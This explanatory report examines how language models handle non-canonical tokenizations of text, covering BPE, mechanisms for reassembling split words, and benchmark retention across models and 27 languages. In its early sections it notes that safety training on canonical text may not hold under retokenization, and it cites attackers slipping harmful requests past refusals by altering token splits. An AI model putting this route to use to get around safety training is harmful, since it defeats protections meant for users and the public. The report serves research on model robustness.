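# How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change a language model's sensitivity to tokenization, and what this means for safety training

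## Tokens, alternative tokenizations and the stages of training

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a common word, a word ending or a punctuation mark, and each has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model runs, and it always splits the same text the same way. The vocabulary nearly always allows other splits too. For example, the word *the* may be one token, but *t* and *he* are also tokens, and together they spell the same word.

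Language models train almost entirely on text split into tokens in the tokenizer's standard way, but they can often process text that is split differently. How well they do so depends a good deal on the training they receive after pretraining. This matters for safety because developers teach models to refuse harmful requests using examples split in the standard way, and the models may not refuse the same requests when they are split differently.

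### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. To build a vocabulary, BPE starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats these steps, counting the new symbols too, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits the text into characters and applies the merges in the order they were learned.

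Sennrich, Haddow and Birch give a toy example with a dictionary of four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. A dot marks the end of a word. The starting vocabulary has eleven symbols, ten letters and the dot, and four merges bring it to fifteen. The word *lower* is not in the dictionary, but the tokenizer can still handle it:

| Merge, in order | *lower* after the merge |
|---|---|
| (start) | l, o, w, e, r, · |
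| r + · → r· | l, o, w, e, r· |
| l + o → lo | lo, w, e, r· |
| lo + w → low | low, e, r· |
| e + r· → er· | low, er· |

Each merge adds an entry to the vocabulary and removes none. The pieces *lo* and *r·* and all the single letters are still in the vocabulary after the last merge, even though the tokenizer uses none of them for *lower*. These pieces make alternative tokenizations possible.

Real tokenizers usually start from bytes, so text in any script has at least one tokenization. Their vocabularies are also far larger. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one with 128,000 entries.

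### One text, many tokenizations

The toy vocabulary offers three ways to write *low* (as *low*, as *lo* and *w*, or as three letters) and three ways to write the ending (*er·*, *e* and *r·*, or three single symbols). No token spans the join, so *lower* has three times three, or nine, tokenizations:

- low, er·
- low, e, r·
- low, e, r, ·
- lo, w, er·
- lo, w, e, r·
- lo, w, e, r, ·
- l, o, w, er·
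- l, o, w, e, r·
- l, o, w, e, r, ·

The tokenization at the top is the canonical one, the only one the tokenizer produces. The other eight are non-canonical, but they use the same vocabulary and spell the same text. The last one is the character-level tokenization, which has a token for every character. It has six tokens and the canonical one has two, so its length ratio is 3. Retokenization means deliberately replacing the canonical tokenization with another.

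The choices multiply from word to word. Two words like *lower* have 81 tokenizations, three have 729, and ten have about 3.5 billion. In general, if each of *n* words has at least two tokenizations, the text has at least 2ⁿ. It is possible to count them without listing them, because every tokenization of the first *i* characters ends in some token and whatever comes before that token is a tokenization of a shorter stretch:

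N(0) = 1, and N(i) = the sum of N(j) over all j < i for which characters j+1 to i form a token.

For *lower·* this gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and finally 9. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a diagram with the same structure, in which every path from the start of the string to its end is one tokenization. With the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, the paper reports 52 tokenizations for the word *Tokens* and more than 10²⁶⁷ for its own abstract.

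The canonical tokenization need not be the shortest or the most natural. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both *Th* and *ing*, yet its tokenizer cuts *Thing* into *T* and *hing*, because that is where the order of the merges leads. The example comes from Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, who also set out the formal picture. Write *x* for a text and *t* for a sequence of tokens. The encoding map τ takes a text to its canonical tokenization. The decoding map κ takes any sequence of tokens back to text, simply by joining the pieces. Encoding and then decoding always returns the original text:

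κ(τ(x)) = x.

*The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) calls a tokenizer with this property "exact". An exact tokenizer τ never gives two different texts the same tokens. Decoding, however, is many-to-one, because joining the pieces discards the boundaries between them. All nine sequences above decode to *lower*, but τ encodes that word as only one of them. A sequence *t* is canonical if and only if τ(κ(t)) = t. Under GPT-2's tokenizer, the tokens *t* and *he* decode to *the*, which encodes as one token, so the pair is not canonical. When software re-encodes tokens that a model has sampled, it performs this same round trip.

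A model assigns probabilities to token sequences, so the probability of a text is strictly a sum over all its tokenizations:

p(x) = Σ p(t), over all t with κ(t) = x.

The last step of the model's computation gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. As Vieira and colleagues point out, non-canonical sequences therefore always contribute to the sum, even if none occurred in the training data.

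### What a model sees at each stage of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token on an enormous collection of text; the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on 33 trillion tokens. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not learned to follow instructions. The text goes through the tokenizer beforehand, so the tokens are normally canonical. However, the DeepSeek-V3 tokenizer has tokens that combine punctuation with a line break, and its developers worried about prompts that stop just before the break, so they split a proportion of these tokens at random during training. A few other training methods deliberately split words at random. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such methods and describes standard training as using only canonical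 tokenizations.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model trains on example instructions with good responses, laid out in a chat template, a fixed format whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The responses may come from people or from other models. One version of Olmo 3, an open model family, was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). This data is normally stored as text and then split by the new model's own tokenizer, so its tokenization is canonical whatever tokens another model used to write it.

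In preference tuning, the model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. The most common method in the open models discussed here is direct preference optimization (DPO). Some of the responses may be the model's own. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built pairs by comparing completions from their fine-tuned model with completions from other models. If the pairs are kept as text, retokenizing them replaces any non-standard tokenizations in the original samples with the standard ones.

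Lambert and colleagues then added a last stage, which they named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, a checker tests the answer, and only a correct answer earns a reward. Training then makes the rewarded outputs more likely. Each complete sampled output is called a rollout. The model is now training on tokens it sampled itself, and these may not be the canonical tokenization of the text. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, give the example of a model that samples *T* and then *he* where its tokenizer would have produced *The*.

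The software determines whether the training update uses those two tokens. If the sampling program passes on plain text, the training program re-encodes it and computes the update on *The*, a token the model did not sample. The reward is unchanged because the text is the same. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that avoids the mismatch by passing on the token numbers unchanged and tokenizing only what is new in a conversation, such as the output of a tool. In either design, the model generates the rest of the rollout with *T* and *he* in its context. Such tokens seem to be rare. In Dong and Qin's audit, re-encoding affected at most 0.08% of sampled tokens.

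The sequence of stages varies, and some Olmo 3 models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Models now also train on their own samples outside reinforcement learning. For the final DeepSeek-V4 models, the developers replaced a mixed reinforcement-learning stage with on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own outputs and learns from the probabilities that more than ten specialist models assign at each step.

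### Understanding, answering and writing

A model might do three different things with non-canonical tokens: understand them, answer them as well as it would answer canonical ones, and write them. Results in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguish the three. In one example, a base model received a character-level request from someone who likes to host guests and wants a recipe. Part of its reply was "you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". The model clearly understood what the message was about but gave a useless answer.

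How well a model handles non-canonical tokenization is usually measured by retention, which is its accuracy on non-canonical input divided by its accuracy on canonical input. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 87.3% on canonical input and 81.2% on randomly tokenized input, a retention of 93%. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct fell from 73.9% to 50.8%, a retention of 69%. Both models must have understood many of the retokenized problems to score that well. A model can read non-canonical tokenizations well and still rarely write them. Zheng and colleagues observed that the instruction-tuned models they tested kept producing canonical tokens even after a non-canonical prompt.

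Reader invariance is the degree to which a model treats different tokenizations of the same input alike. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, formalize this by treating the model as a function *f* from token sequences to outputs. The model is invariant if f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two tokenizations t₁ and t₂ of one text, and the distance between the two outputs measures how far it falls short. The output can be an answer, a set of probabilities or an internal state. The choice matters because a model that got every question wrong under both tokenizations would look perfectly invariant if only its scores were compared. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, note that neither extreme is very interesting, since retokenization would only corrupt the prompt if the model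 had no invariance and would do nothing if invariance were perfect, and trained models fall in between.

Writer invariance is the degree to which a model assigns non-negligible probability to non-canonical tokenizations of what it writes. It is usually low. In Geh and colleagues' measurements, Llama 2 puts nearly all the probability of *Tokens* on the canonical tokenization. In one of the odd exceptions, Google's Gemma assigns a probability of about 0.52 to *tongueless* split into *tongue* and *less*, and about 0.47 to the canonical tokenization, which ignores the word's structure. Low writer invariance is not obviously a fault. Vieira and colleagues regard any probability on non-canonical sequences as a mistake and develop ways to remove it, whereas Geh and colleagues improved accuracy on question-answering tests by combining the probabilities of several tokenizations.

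### Where non-canonical input comes from

The most direct source of alternative tokenizations is a person who can give the model tokens instead of text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip the tokenizer and feed in any token sequence, as experiments on retokenization do. A hosted service that accepts only text runs the tokenizer itself, so its users cannot normally choose the tokens.

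They do choose where their text stops, however, and if the model continues that text directly, a token has to end there. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this partial token problem in *Are you going to finish that?*. One example is a prompt that ends in "natural language processin". In the training data of Llama 3.2 1B, "processing" is always a single token, so the separate tokens *process* and *in* are evidence that the next letter is not *g*. The model gives *g* a probability of 0.002, and the whole phrase is about thirty million times less likely with this forced break than in its canonical tokenization. The problem can also happen when a prompt ends with a complete word. In Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. Runs of punctuation in programming code cause the same problem.

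Changing the tokenizer after training is another source, and Ghosh and Jyothi give several reasons for doing so, such as saving memory or serving a new language better. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) includes a method for pruning a vocabulary by removing tokens that the tokenizer never merges into longer ones, along with the merges that produce them. In the toy example, *er·* is such a token. Without it, *lower* becomes *low*, *e*, *r·*. That is now the tokenizer's standard output, but a model trained with the old tokenizer would never have seen *lower* split that way.

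The remaining source of non-canonical tokens is the model's own output, which can contain them without any action by an attacker or engineer. Each token a model samples becomes part of its context, so a non-canonical token early in a long chain of reasoning stays there until the end, unless a program converts the text back into tokens in between. This can happen even in a service that accepts and returns only text.

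The later stages of training could strengthen or weaken invariance. Nearly all the text in those stages is canonically tokenized, which might tie a model more closely to its tokenizer. But the same stages also teach the model to give a sensible answer to whatever the user types, which could make the exact tokenization matter less. The effect may also differ between reading and writing, particularly once the model trains on its own samples.

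The other question is whether safety training without non-canonical input still works on such input. If a model learns to refuse a request because of what the request means, a new tokenization should change little. But its refusals might also depend partly on the particular tokens in the training examples. Ghosh and Jyothi cite earlier work in which attackers got harmful requests past a model's safety training by changing the tokenization but not the text, which is a reason to doubt that refusals depend on meaning alone.

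## How a model reassembles words that have been split differently

Retokenization changes a model's input from the first step, when the model looks up each token in a table of embeddings. The table holds a separate list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and nothing in it links the entry for *the* to the entries for *t* and *he*. To treat both tokenizations alike, the model has to connect *t* and *he* with *the* in later processing.

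That processing runs through a stack of layers, often about 32 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Each token position has a hidden state, a vector that starts as the token's embedding and changes at every layer. Within a layer, attention adds information from earlier positions, and a small neural network called the MLP then transforms the hidden state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the last position. Researchers can compare the hidden states for two tokenizations of the same text and see at which layer they become similar.

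### What models learn about spelling

A model trained on tokens learns a good deal about their letters, even though it never receives the letters themselves. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2022 papers, by Kaushal and Mahowald and by Itzhak and Levy, which found that token embeddings retain much of the character-level structure of words. Larger models generally do better, according to the literature review by Steger and colleagues.

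Models have incomplete information about the letters in their tokens. Jain and colleagues recall that leading models could do complicated mathematics but seemingly could not count the letters in a word. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about letters, such as which of four words ends in *o*. A model with 50 million parameters did poorly after ordinary pretraining, but much better when its pretraining included random splits. A Llama model with a billion parameters scored 94% without any such pretraining.

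Answering questions about letters requires a model to recover the spelling of a token, while reading a retokenized word requires it to combine pieces into a whole word. A model might be good at one and poor at the other, so the evidence from letter questions only makes reassembly plausible. Examining the model's hidden states is a more direct test of reassembly.

### How far retokenization moves the hidden state

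Jain and colleagues looked at the last token of a prompt. Let h(t₀) be its hidden state at some layer when the prompt has its canonical tokenization t₀, and h(t) the hidden state when the prompt has another tokenization t. The displacement is the difference between the two:

x = h(t) − h(t₀).

A perfectly invariant model would have a displacement of zero. For *S* alternative tokenizations of a prompt and hidden states with *D* components, the paper reports two statistics at each layer:

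mean = ‖x̄‖, where x̄ is the average of the *S* displacements

variance = Σ ‖x − x̄‖² / ((D − 1)S), with the sum over the *S* tokenizations.

The mean displacement is large if alternative tokenizations shift the hidden state in a consistent direction, and the variance is large if they produce hidden states far from each other. Suppose hidden states had only two components and two tokenizations gave displacements of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The mean displacement is (3, 0), which has length 3, and the variance is 1. Displacements of (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same variance, but their mean is 0 because they cancel out.

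The model was OLMo-2 7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The prompts came from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and each canonical token had a 50% chance of being replaced with a random split. Over pretraining, both statistics fell considerably, though not to zero, in every layer except the last, where the mean grew.

The exception matters because the model computes its output from the last layer. The values for layer 32 differ from those for layer 31 only by a normalization step, which divides the vector by its overall size and then rescales each component by a learned factor, so the growth must come from that step. The hidden states at layer 31 may have shrunk during training along with the displacements, leaving the displacements smaller in absolute terms but not relative to the hidden states. Alternatively, the learned factors may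 have grown. The two statistics cannot separate these explanations because both measure absolute distance. For the same reason, the fall in the earlier layers is not conclusive evidence that the tokenizations converged.

Jain and colleagues ran the same measurement with typos. They doubled letters in the problem descriptions or replaced them with letters from neighbouring keys, then tokenized the misspelled text canonically. The mean displacement followed the same pattern, falling in every layer except the last, where it grew. Some of the decline under retokenization may therefore reflect a general tolerance for small disturbances. However, a misspelled word usually breaks into different tokens too, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of typos from that of retokenization.

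Another of their experiments is better evidence that the model matches the pieces to the words. They gave OLMo-2 7B a Wikipedia passage in a non-canonical tokenization, followed by the same passage in its canonical tokenization, with a note that the two texts were identical. They then measured the model's average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token) on the second copy. Without the first copy, surprisal was about 2.5 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8%. With it, surprisal fell to about 0.06 nats, a typical probability of 94%. The ability developed during pretraining, and predictions with the first copy kept improving at later checkpoints, after predictions without it had stopped improving.

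The same result also suggests low writer invariance. A model that recognized the passage but assigned equal probability to every tokenization of the second copy could still have had up to about 0.69 nats of uncertainty per token. OLMo-2's much lower figure suggests that it recognized the passage from the non-canonical copy and predicted that the second copy would be canonical.

### Joining two pieces of a word

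Researchers call the reassembly of words from tokens detokenization. Models need it for ordinary text too, since many rare words and names have no token of their own. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes it as a core process that takes place across the layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) supports this by analysing a model's weights without running any text through it, and finds that early attention is stronger between related tokens that are close together.

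In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the steps in more detail by taking English words that have their own token and splitting them in two. They measured success by canonicity, the similarity between the hidden state at the second piece and the hidden state for the whole word, both taken near the end of the model. Canonicity varies a lot between splits, even of the same word. In Llama 2 7B, *ad* + *vanced* leads to nearly the same predictions as *advanced*, such as "technology". After *advance* + *d*, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*. The most likely next token matched that of the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

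Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find which parts of the model join the pieces, saving a component's output for one word and inserting it while the model processed another. The model reconstructs *poor* well from *po* + *or*, but reconstructs *error* badly from *err* + *or*. The second piece is the same in both, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece through attention. When the researchers inserted the attention output for *poor* into the run for *error*, at the second of the model's 32 layers, the final hidden state moved towards *poor*. Over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap to a successful reconstruction. A comparable swap in ordinary two-word phrases, such as *the cat* and *a cat*, had about an eighth of the effect, so the layer seems to do something particular with split words.

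Pairs that share their first piece gave the opposite result. For example, *fo* + *lder* works well but *fo* + *od* does not. Swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries information about the first piece to the second, and the MLP combines the two into something close to the whole word.

Reassembling a word takes more layers when it is split into more pieces. For words in two pieces, the hidden state had most of the necessary information by layer 2 (counting from 0), and for words in six pieces, by layer 6. The middle pieces pass information along, each about one layer after the one before it. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, although models with an older way of encoding token positions spread them over more layers.

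### Recovering words from single characters

Character-level tokenization is the extreme case, and Yang and colleagues studied it in three instruction-tuned models. They wanted to know whether the models work with the characters directly or first reconstruct the canonical tokens. Their recovery score measures how many of those tokens they can find in the hidden states at a given layer:

1. They give the model the character-level tokenization of the text.
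2. They compare the hidden state at each character with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the five best matches.
3. They pool the matches from all positions.
4. The score is the share of the text's distinct canonical tokens that appear in the pool.

If "What is natural gas?" has five canonical tokens and four of them are in the pool, the score is 80%. Pooling could exaggerate recovery, since a token counts even if it appears in the wrong place in the sentence. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting a token only if it appeared at its own characters. The scores were slightly lower but followed the same pattern across the layers. Splitting the text at random gave similar results to splitting it into single characters.

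Gemma-2-9B recovers most of the words in its early layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovers about a quarter early on and most of the rest only in the middle to late layers.

A token could be detectable in the hidden states without having any influence on the answer. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words. Each token *t* has an output embedding w, the vector that the model uses to compute the token's probability as a next token. At the characters of each word, they subtracted the part of the hidden state that points in that direction:

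h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w.

If w has length one, the hidden state keeps no component along w and is otherwise unchanged. Removing this component from an early layer through the last reduced accuracy substantially. Starting in a later layer did little harm, so the model seems to use the word mainly in the early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing only the small group of words that the model recovers early caused most of the loss of accuracy.

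The recovery score in this test uses input embeddings, while the removal uses output embeddings. These are the same vectors in the Gemma models but separate ones in Qwen2.5-7B, so the removal there does not target exactly what the score measures. Removing an unrelated direction of the same size would help show whether the damage is specific to the word.

The last experiment blocked attention between characters of the same word (in-group attention) but left attention between words intact. Blocking in-group attention from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially, and blocking it only in later layers had much less effect. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models. This agrees well with Busigin and Pinter's finding that early attention combines the pieces of a word.

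Yang and colleagues split "What is the capital of France?" into individual characters, and the model gave "Paris" a probability of more than 99.9%. When they blocked attention among the six letters of *France* only, "Paris" fell to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still answered with a capital city, but it had largely lost the information about which country the question named.

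### Why recovery does not predict robustness

If word recovery explains why models can read characters, one might expect the models that recover more words to lose less accuracy. The results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, do not fit:

| Model | Accuracy, canonical | Points lost with characters | Highest recovery score in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 | 96.8% |
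| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 35.8 | 69.9% |

Qwen recovers the fewest words but loses the least accuracy. Llama recovers more words than Qwen on all four benchmarks in the study, but its accuracy falls by 31 to 36 points on each, compared with 2 to 9 for Qwen. Qwen recovers 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of tokens with five or more characters, which probably include many of the words that matter most to a question.

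Timing explains part of this, because the table gives each model's best layer, and Llama's best layers come late, when removing the recovered words hardly affects the answer. Within a family, the models that recover more words early are more robust, but they are also larger. Qwen2.5 loses 24.5 points on ARC-Easy at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Gemma-2 loses 33.7 points at 2 billion and 3.5 at 9 billion.

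Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B recovers words in much the same way as Qwen2.5-7B, layer by layer, yet loses 58.4 points. Yang and colleagues tested two design features and found that neither explains the differences between model families.

The score may also miss some words that a model recovers, because it counts a word only if the hidden state resembles that word's embedding. A model might represent the word in another form that later layers can use equally well. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge the same limitation in canonicity, which compares a split word only with the model's own representation of the whole word. A low score on either measure is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to understand a word. A high recovery score also doesn't guarantee a good answer, because the model still has to use the words it recovers.

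Differences also remain in how models represent whole sentences. Ghosh and Jyothi used the final hidden state of a sentence's last token as a summary of the sentence and searched with it for the translation in another language. In all three instruction-tuned models they tested, the search found the right translation less often with random or character-level tokenization than with canonical tokenization. The drop was generally smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

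Moving the boundaries between tokens lowers accuracy even when the number of tokens hardly changes. On multilingual science questions, Ghosh and Jyothi restricted the alternative tokenizations to those within 5% of the canonical length, and most of the drop in accuracy remained. Longer inputs are therefore not the main reason for such losses.

### Whether later training changes the mechanism

Neither of the two main studies measured how instruction tuning or reinforcement learning changes this process. Jain and colleagues tracked hidden states only during pretraining, and for the later stages they tracked only the model's coding results. Yang and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, with no earlier versions for comparison.

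The twelve models that Busigin and Pinter studied appear to be base models. They combine the pieces of a word through early attention, as Yang and colleagues' tuned models do, so instruction tuning probably does not create the mechanism. Zheng and colleagues found that base models already understand non-canonical text, which is consistent with this.

Later training could still make reassembly more reliable, or change how the model uses the result. Both studies include Gemma-2-2B, but their results cannot be compared directly. Busigin and Pinter measured how well the base model joins a few pieces of a single word, while Yang and colleagues measured how many words the instruction-tuned model recovers from whole questions split into characters. No published study seems to have compared a base model with its tuned versions, layer by layer, on the same split words.

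The closest evidence on instruction tuning is an experiment by Steger and colleagues, which compares two kinds of fine-tuning. They drew 50 random tokenizations of each of a set of common English words and measured, at every layer, how far the resulting hidden states were from those of the canonical tokenization. They first scaled all hidden states to the same length, which avoids the problem with absolute distances in Jain and colleagues' measurements. The distances were smaller on average in models fine-tuned on randomly varied tokenizations than in models fine-tuned only on canonical text. Fine-tuning can therefore bring the hidden states closer together, at least if the examples include many tokenizations. Ordinary instruction tuning uses canonical text, and its effect on these distances is still unknown.

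## How much performance instruction-tuned models keep

Zheng and colleagues ran the largest English-language test of retokenization, using three instruction-tuned models and 20 benchmarks. Eleven benchmarks are multiple choice, and the models had to answer them without any reasoning. The other nine require free-form answers. They include trivia, school mathematics and AlpacaEval, in which another model judges which of two responses is better.

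The random tokenizations in this test split canonical tokens into smaller ones, and every possible finer tokenization was equally likely. The table gives average retention:

| Model | Tokenization | Multiple choice | Short answer | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | random | 92.4% | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | character-level | 89.2% | 92.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | random | 85.6% | 90.3% | 87.7% |
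| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | character-level | 76.8% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | random | 71.2% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | character-level | 59.2% | 65.4% | 62.0% |

These averages combine tasks with very different losses. With random tokenization, Qwen lost 2.2 points on the school science questions of ARC-Easy but 16.8 points on Winograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Qwen and Llama both lost less than a point on DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage. Qwen also did well in Chinese, where it lost 3.6 points on a knowledge test and 2.0 on school mathematics with character-level tokenization.

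At least some of these numbers replicate. Yang and colleagues tested the same Qwen model with character-level tokenization on four of the multiple-choice benchmarks and found performance losses all within 1.4 points of Zheng and colleagues' results.

The way a test is run also matters. In the 20-benchmark study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 12.6 points on ARC-Easy. Steger and colleagues split the questions more heavily, with about three splits for every canonical token, yet an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 4.4 points on the same benchmark, falling from 78.2% to 73.8%. They first showed the model ten solved examples in canonical tokenization, and they scored it by the probability it gave to each answer option, so it did not have to write anything. Some of the 12.6-point loss may therefore come from the model failing to answer in the required form, although the two Llama models may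 also be different versions.

### Correcting for guessing

Retention makes poor results on multiple-choice tests look better than they are. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random tokenization. That is a retention of 51%, which sounds as if the model kept half its ability. But a model that understood nothing could score 25% by guessing among four options. If *g* is the score expected from guessing, the share of the model's margin over guessing that survives is:

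(non-canonical accuracy − g) / (canonical accuracy − g) = (39.6 − 25) / (77.0 − 25) = 28%.

This figure is a new calculation from the published scores and does not appear in the paper. Similar corrections for guessing are common. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of models' understanding of audiovisual art, uses (accuracy − g) / (1 − g), so that guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect result scores 1. *SMELT* (2026), a study of how language models improve with scale, reports a "centered accuracy" with the same two endpoints. Dividing one such score by another gives the formula above.

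Here is the same calculation for random tokenization, averaged over ten of the eleven multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Average retention | Average share of margin over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84% | 70% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 70% | 47% |

Without Winogrande, the order of the models stays the same, but the gaps between them grow. Winogrande is a harder version of Winograd with two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%. Qwen scored only 46.0% with canonical tokenization, so it had no advantage over guessing to lose. OLMo-2 fell from 58.6% to 50.8%, which counts as 87% retention even though it lost almost all of its advantage over guessing.

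Mistral-7B is the most extreme case. In tests by Yang and colleagues, its ARC-Easy score fell 58.4 points to 25.1%. Its retention is 30%, even though it was doing no better than chance.

The correction is imperfect because it assumes that a model picks an option at random when it can't work out the answer. A model that replies in the wrong format can score below *g*, and one that favours a particular letter may score slightly above or below *g*, depending on the answer key. Even so, the corrected figures are a better guide to how much understanding the model keeps.

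### Tasks where another tokenization helps

Zheng and colleagues also looked for tasks that a different tokenization might make easier, and found four for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
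| Adding or subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The alternative was character-level tokenization for everything except the arithmetic. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes *100*, *000*, *0*. For the arithmetic, the researchers grouped digits from the right instead, giving *1*, *000*, *000*.

The idea comes from Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*. They could send only text to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they used commas to force the digits to be grouped from the right. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as # and $, worked about as well, so the gain did not come from commas being common in the training data. The extra tokens did not cause it either, since separators that grouped the digits from the left gave no similar gain.

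Most of GPT-3.5's errors were on sums with more digits than either of the numbers being added. One of the questions in the 20-benchmark paper's arithmetic test shows what goes wrong. Grouped from the left, it is:

849 207 991 3 + 487 727 848 2 = 133 693 583 95

The group *849* starts at the billions, but *133* starts at the tens of billions, so the groups in the answer do not line up with those in the question. Grouped from the right, they do:

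8 492 079 913 + 4 877 278 482 = 13 369 358 395

When the answer was longer in this way, GPT-3.5 got only about 8% of left-grouped sums right. This may not fully explain Llama's gain, because Zheng and colleagues regrouped only the digits in the question. Models usually write canonical tokens, so Llama probably still grouped the digits in its answers from the left.

Character-level tokenization does not help with every task that involves spelling. All three models did worse with it on CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, which tests whether models can manipulate letters, words and sentences. Llama lost 15.3 points. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on the letters in English words, also suggests that tokenization plays a limited role. The number of times a letter occurs in a word is a much better predictor of whether models count it correctly than how the word is tokenized. A seven-point gain in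 letter counting is compatible with this finding.

Retokenization can also help with individual problems even though it lowers the average. Jain and colleagues found a few programming problems that were solved only with non-canonical prompts. For five problems they examined more closely, only 20 of 1,280 random tokenizations led to a working program. Sampling several answers to the canonical prompt solved more problems overall.

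### Results in 27 languages

English is probably an easy case, because it makes up so much of the training data and has many whole words in the vocabulary. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages. They used two short-answer tasks, mathematics problems (MGSM) and questions about a passage (MLQA), and four multiple-choice tasks. They retokenized the whole prompt, including the instructions and the answer options, but not the system prompt or special tokens. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy, which is 100% minus retention:

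| Model | Random | Character-level |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B is in both studies, and its average drop with random tokenization in the multilingual study is about twice its 12.3% drop on the English benchmarks. The studies also use different tasks and prompts, so language may not be the only cause. But English was also one of the more stable languages within the multilingual study.

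Ghosh and Jyothi link these differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens that the tokenizer uses per word. They fitted a logistic regression to the ARC science questions to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly after retokenization. The predictors were whether it had answered correctly with canonical tokenization and how fragmented the canonical text was. For English, the result was:

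log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 3.42 × (1 if correct with canonical tokenization, otherwise 0) − 1.11 × fragmentation.

One extra token per word therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.11), or about one third. The estimate for Chinese is similar (−0.97), but those for Italian and Basque are only about −0.15 and −0.14, which would reduce the odds by about 13%.

The regression is weaker evidence than it may seem that fragmentation makes some *languages* more sensitive. It compares questions within a single language, and the paper gives results for only four languages. Fragmented questions also tend to contain rare or technical words, which could make them harder to read in any unfamiliar form. Similarly, the model often saw less of the highly fragmented languages in training. The study does not separate these causes, as its authors acknowledge.

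A model can look robust when its tokenizer already splits text into very small pieces, because there is little left to split. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Tamil and Bengali, out of their main analysis for this reason. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 possible tokenizations with Qwen's vocabulary and about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma's. Character-level tokenization of Gujarati lowered Qwen3-8B's ARC score by 1.5 points and Gemma-3-12B's by 10.4. The canonical tokenization was already close to character level for Qwen, so Qwen's small loss is weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar splits.

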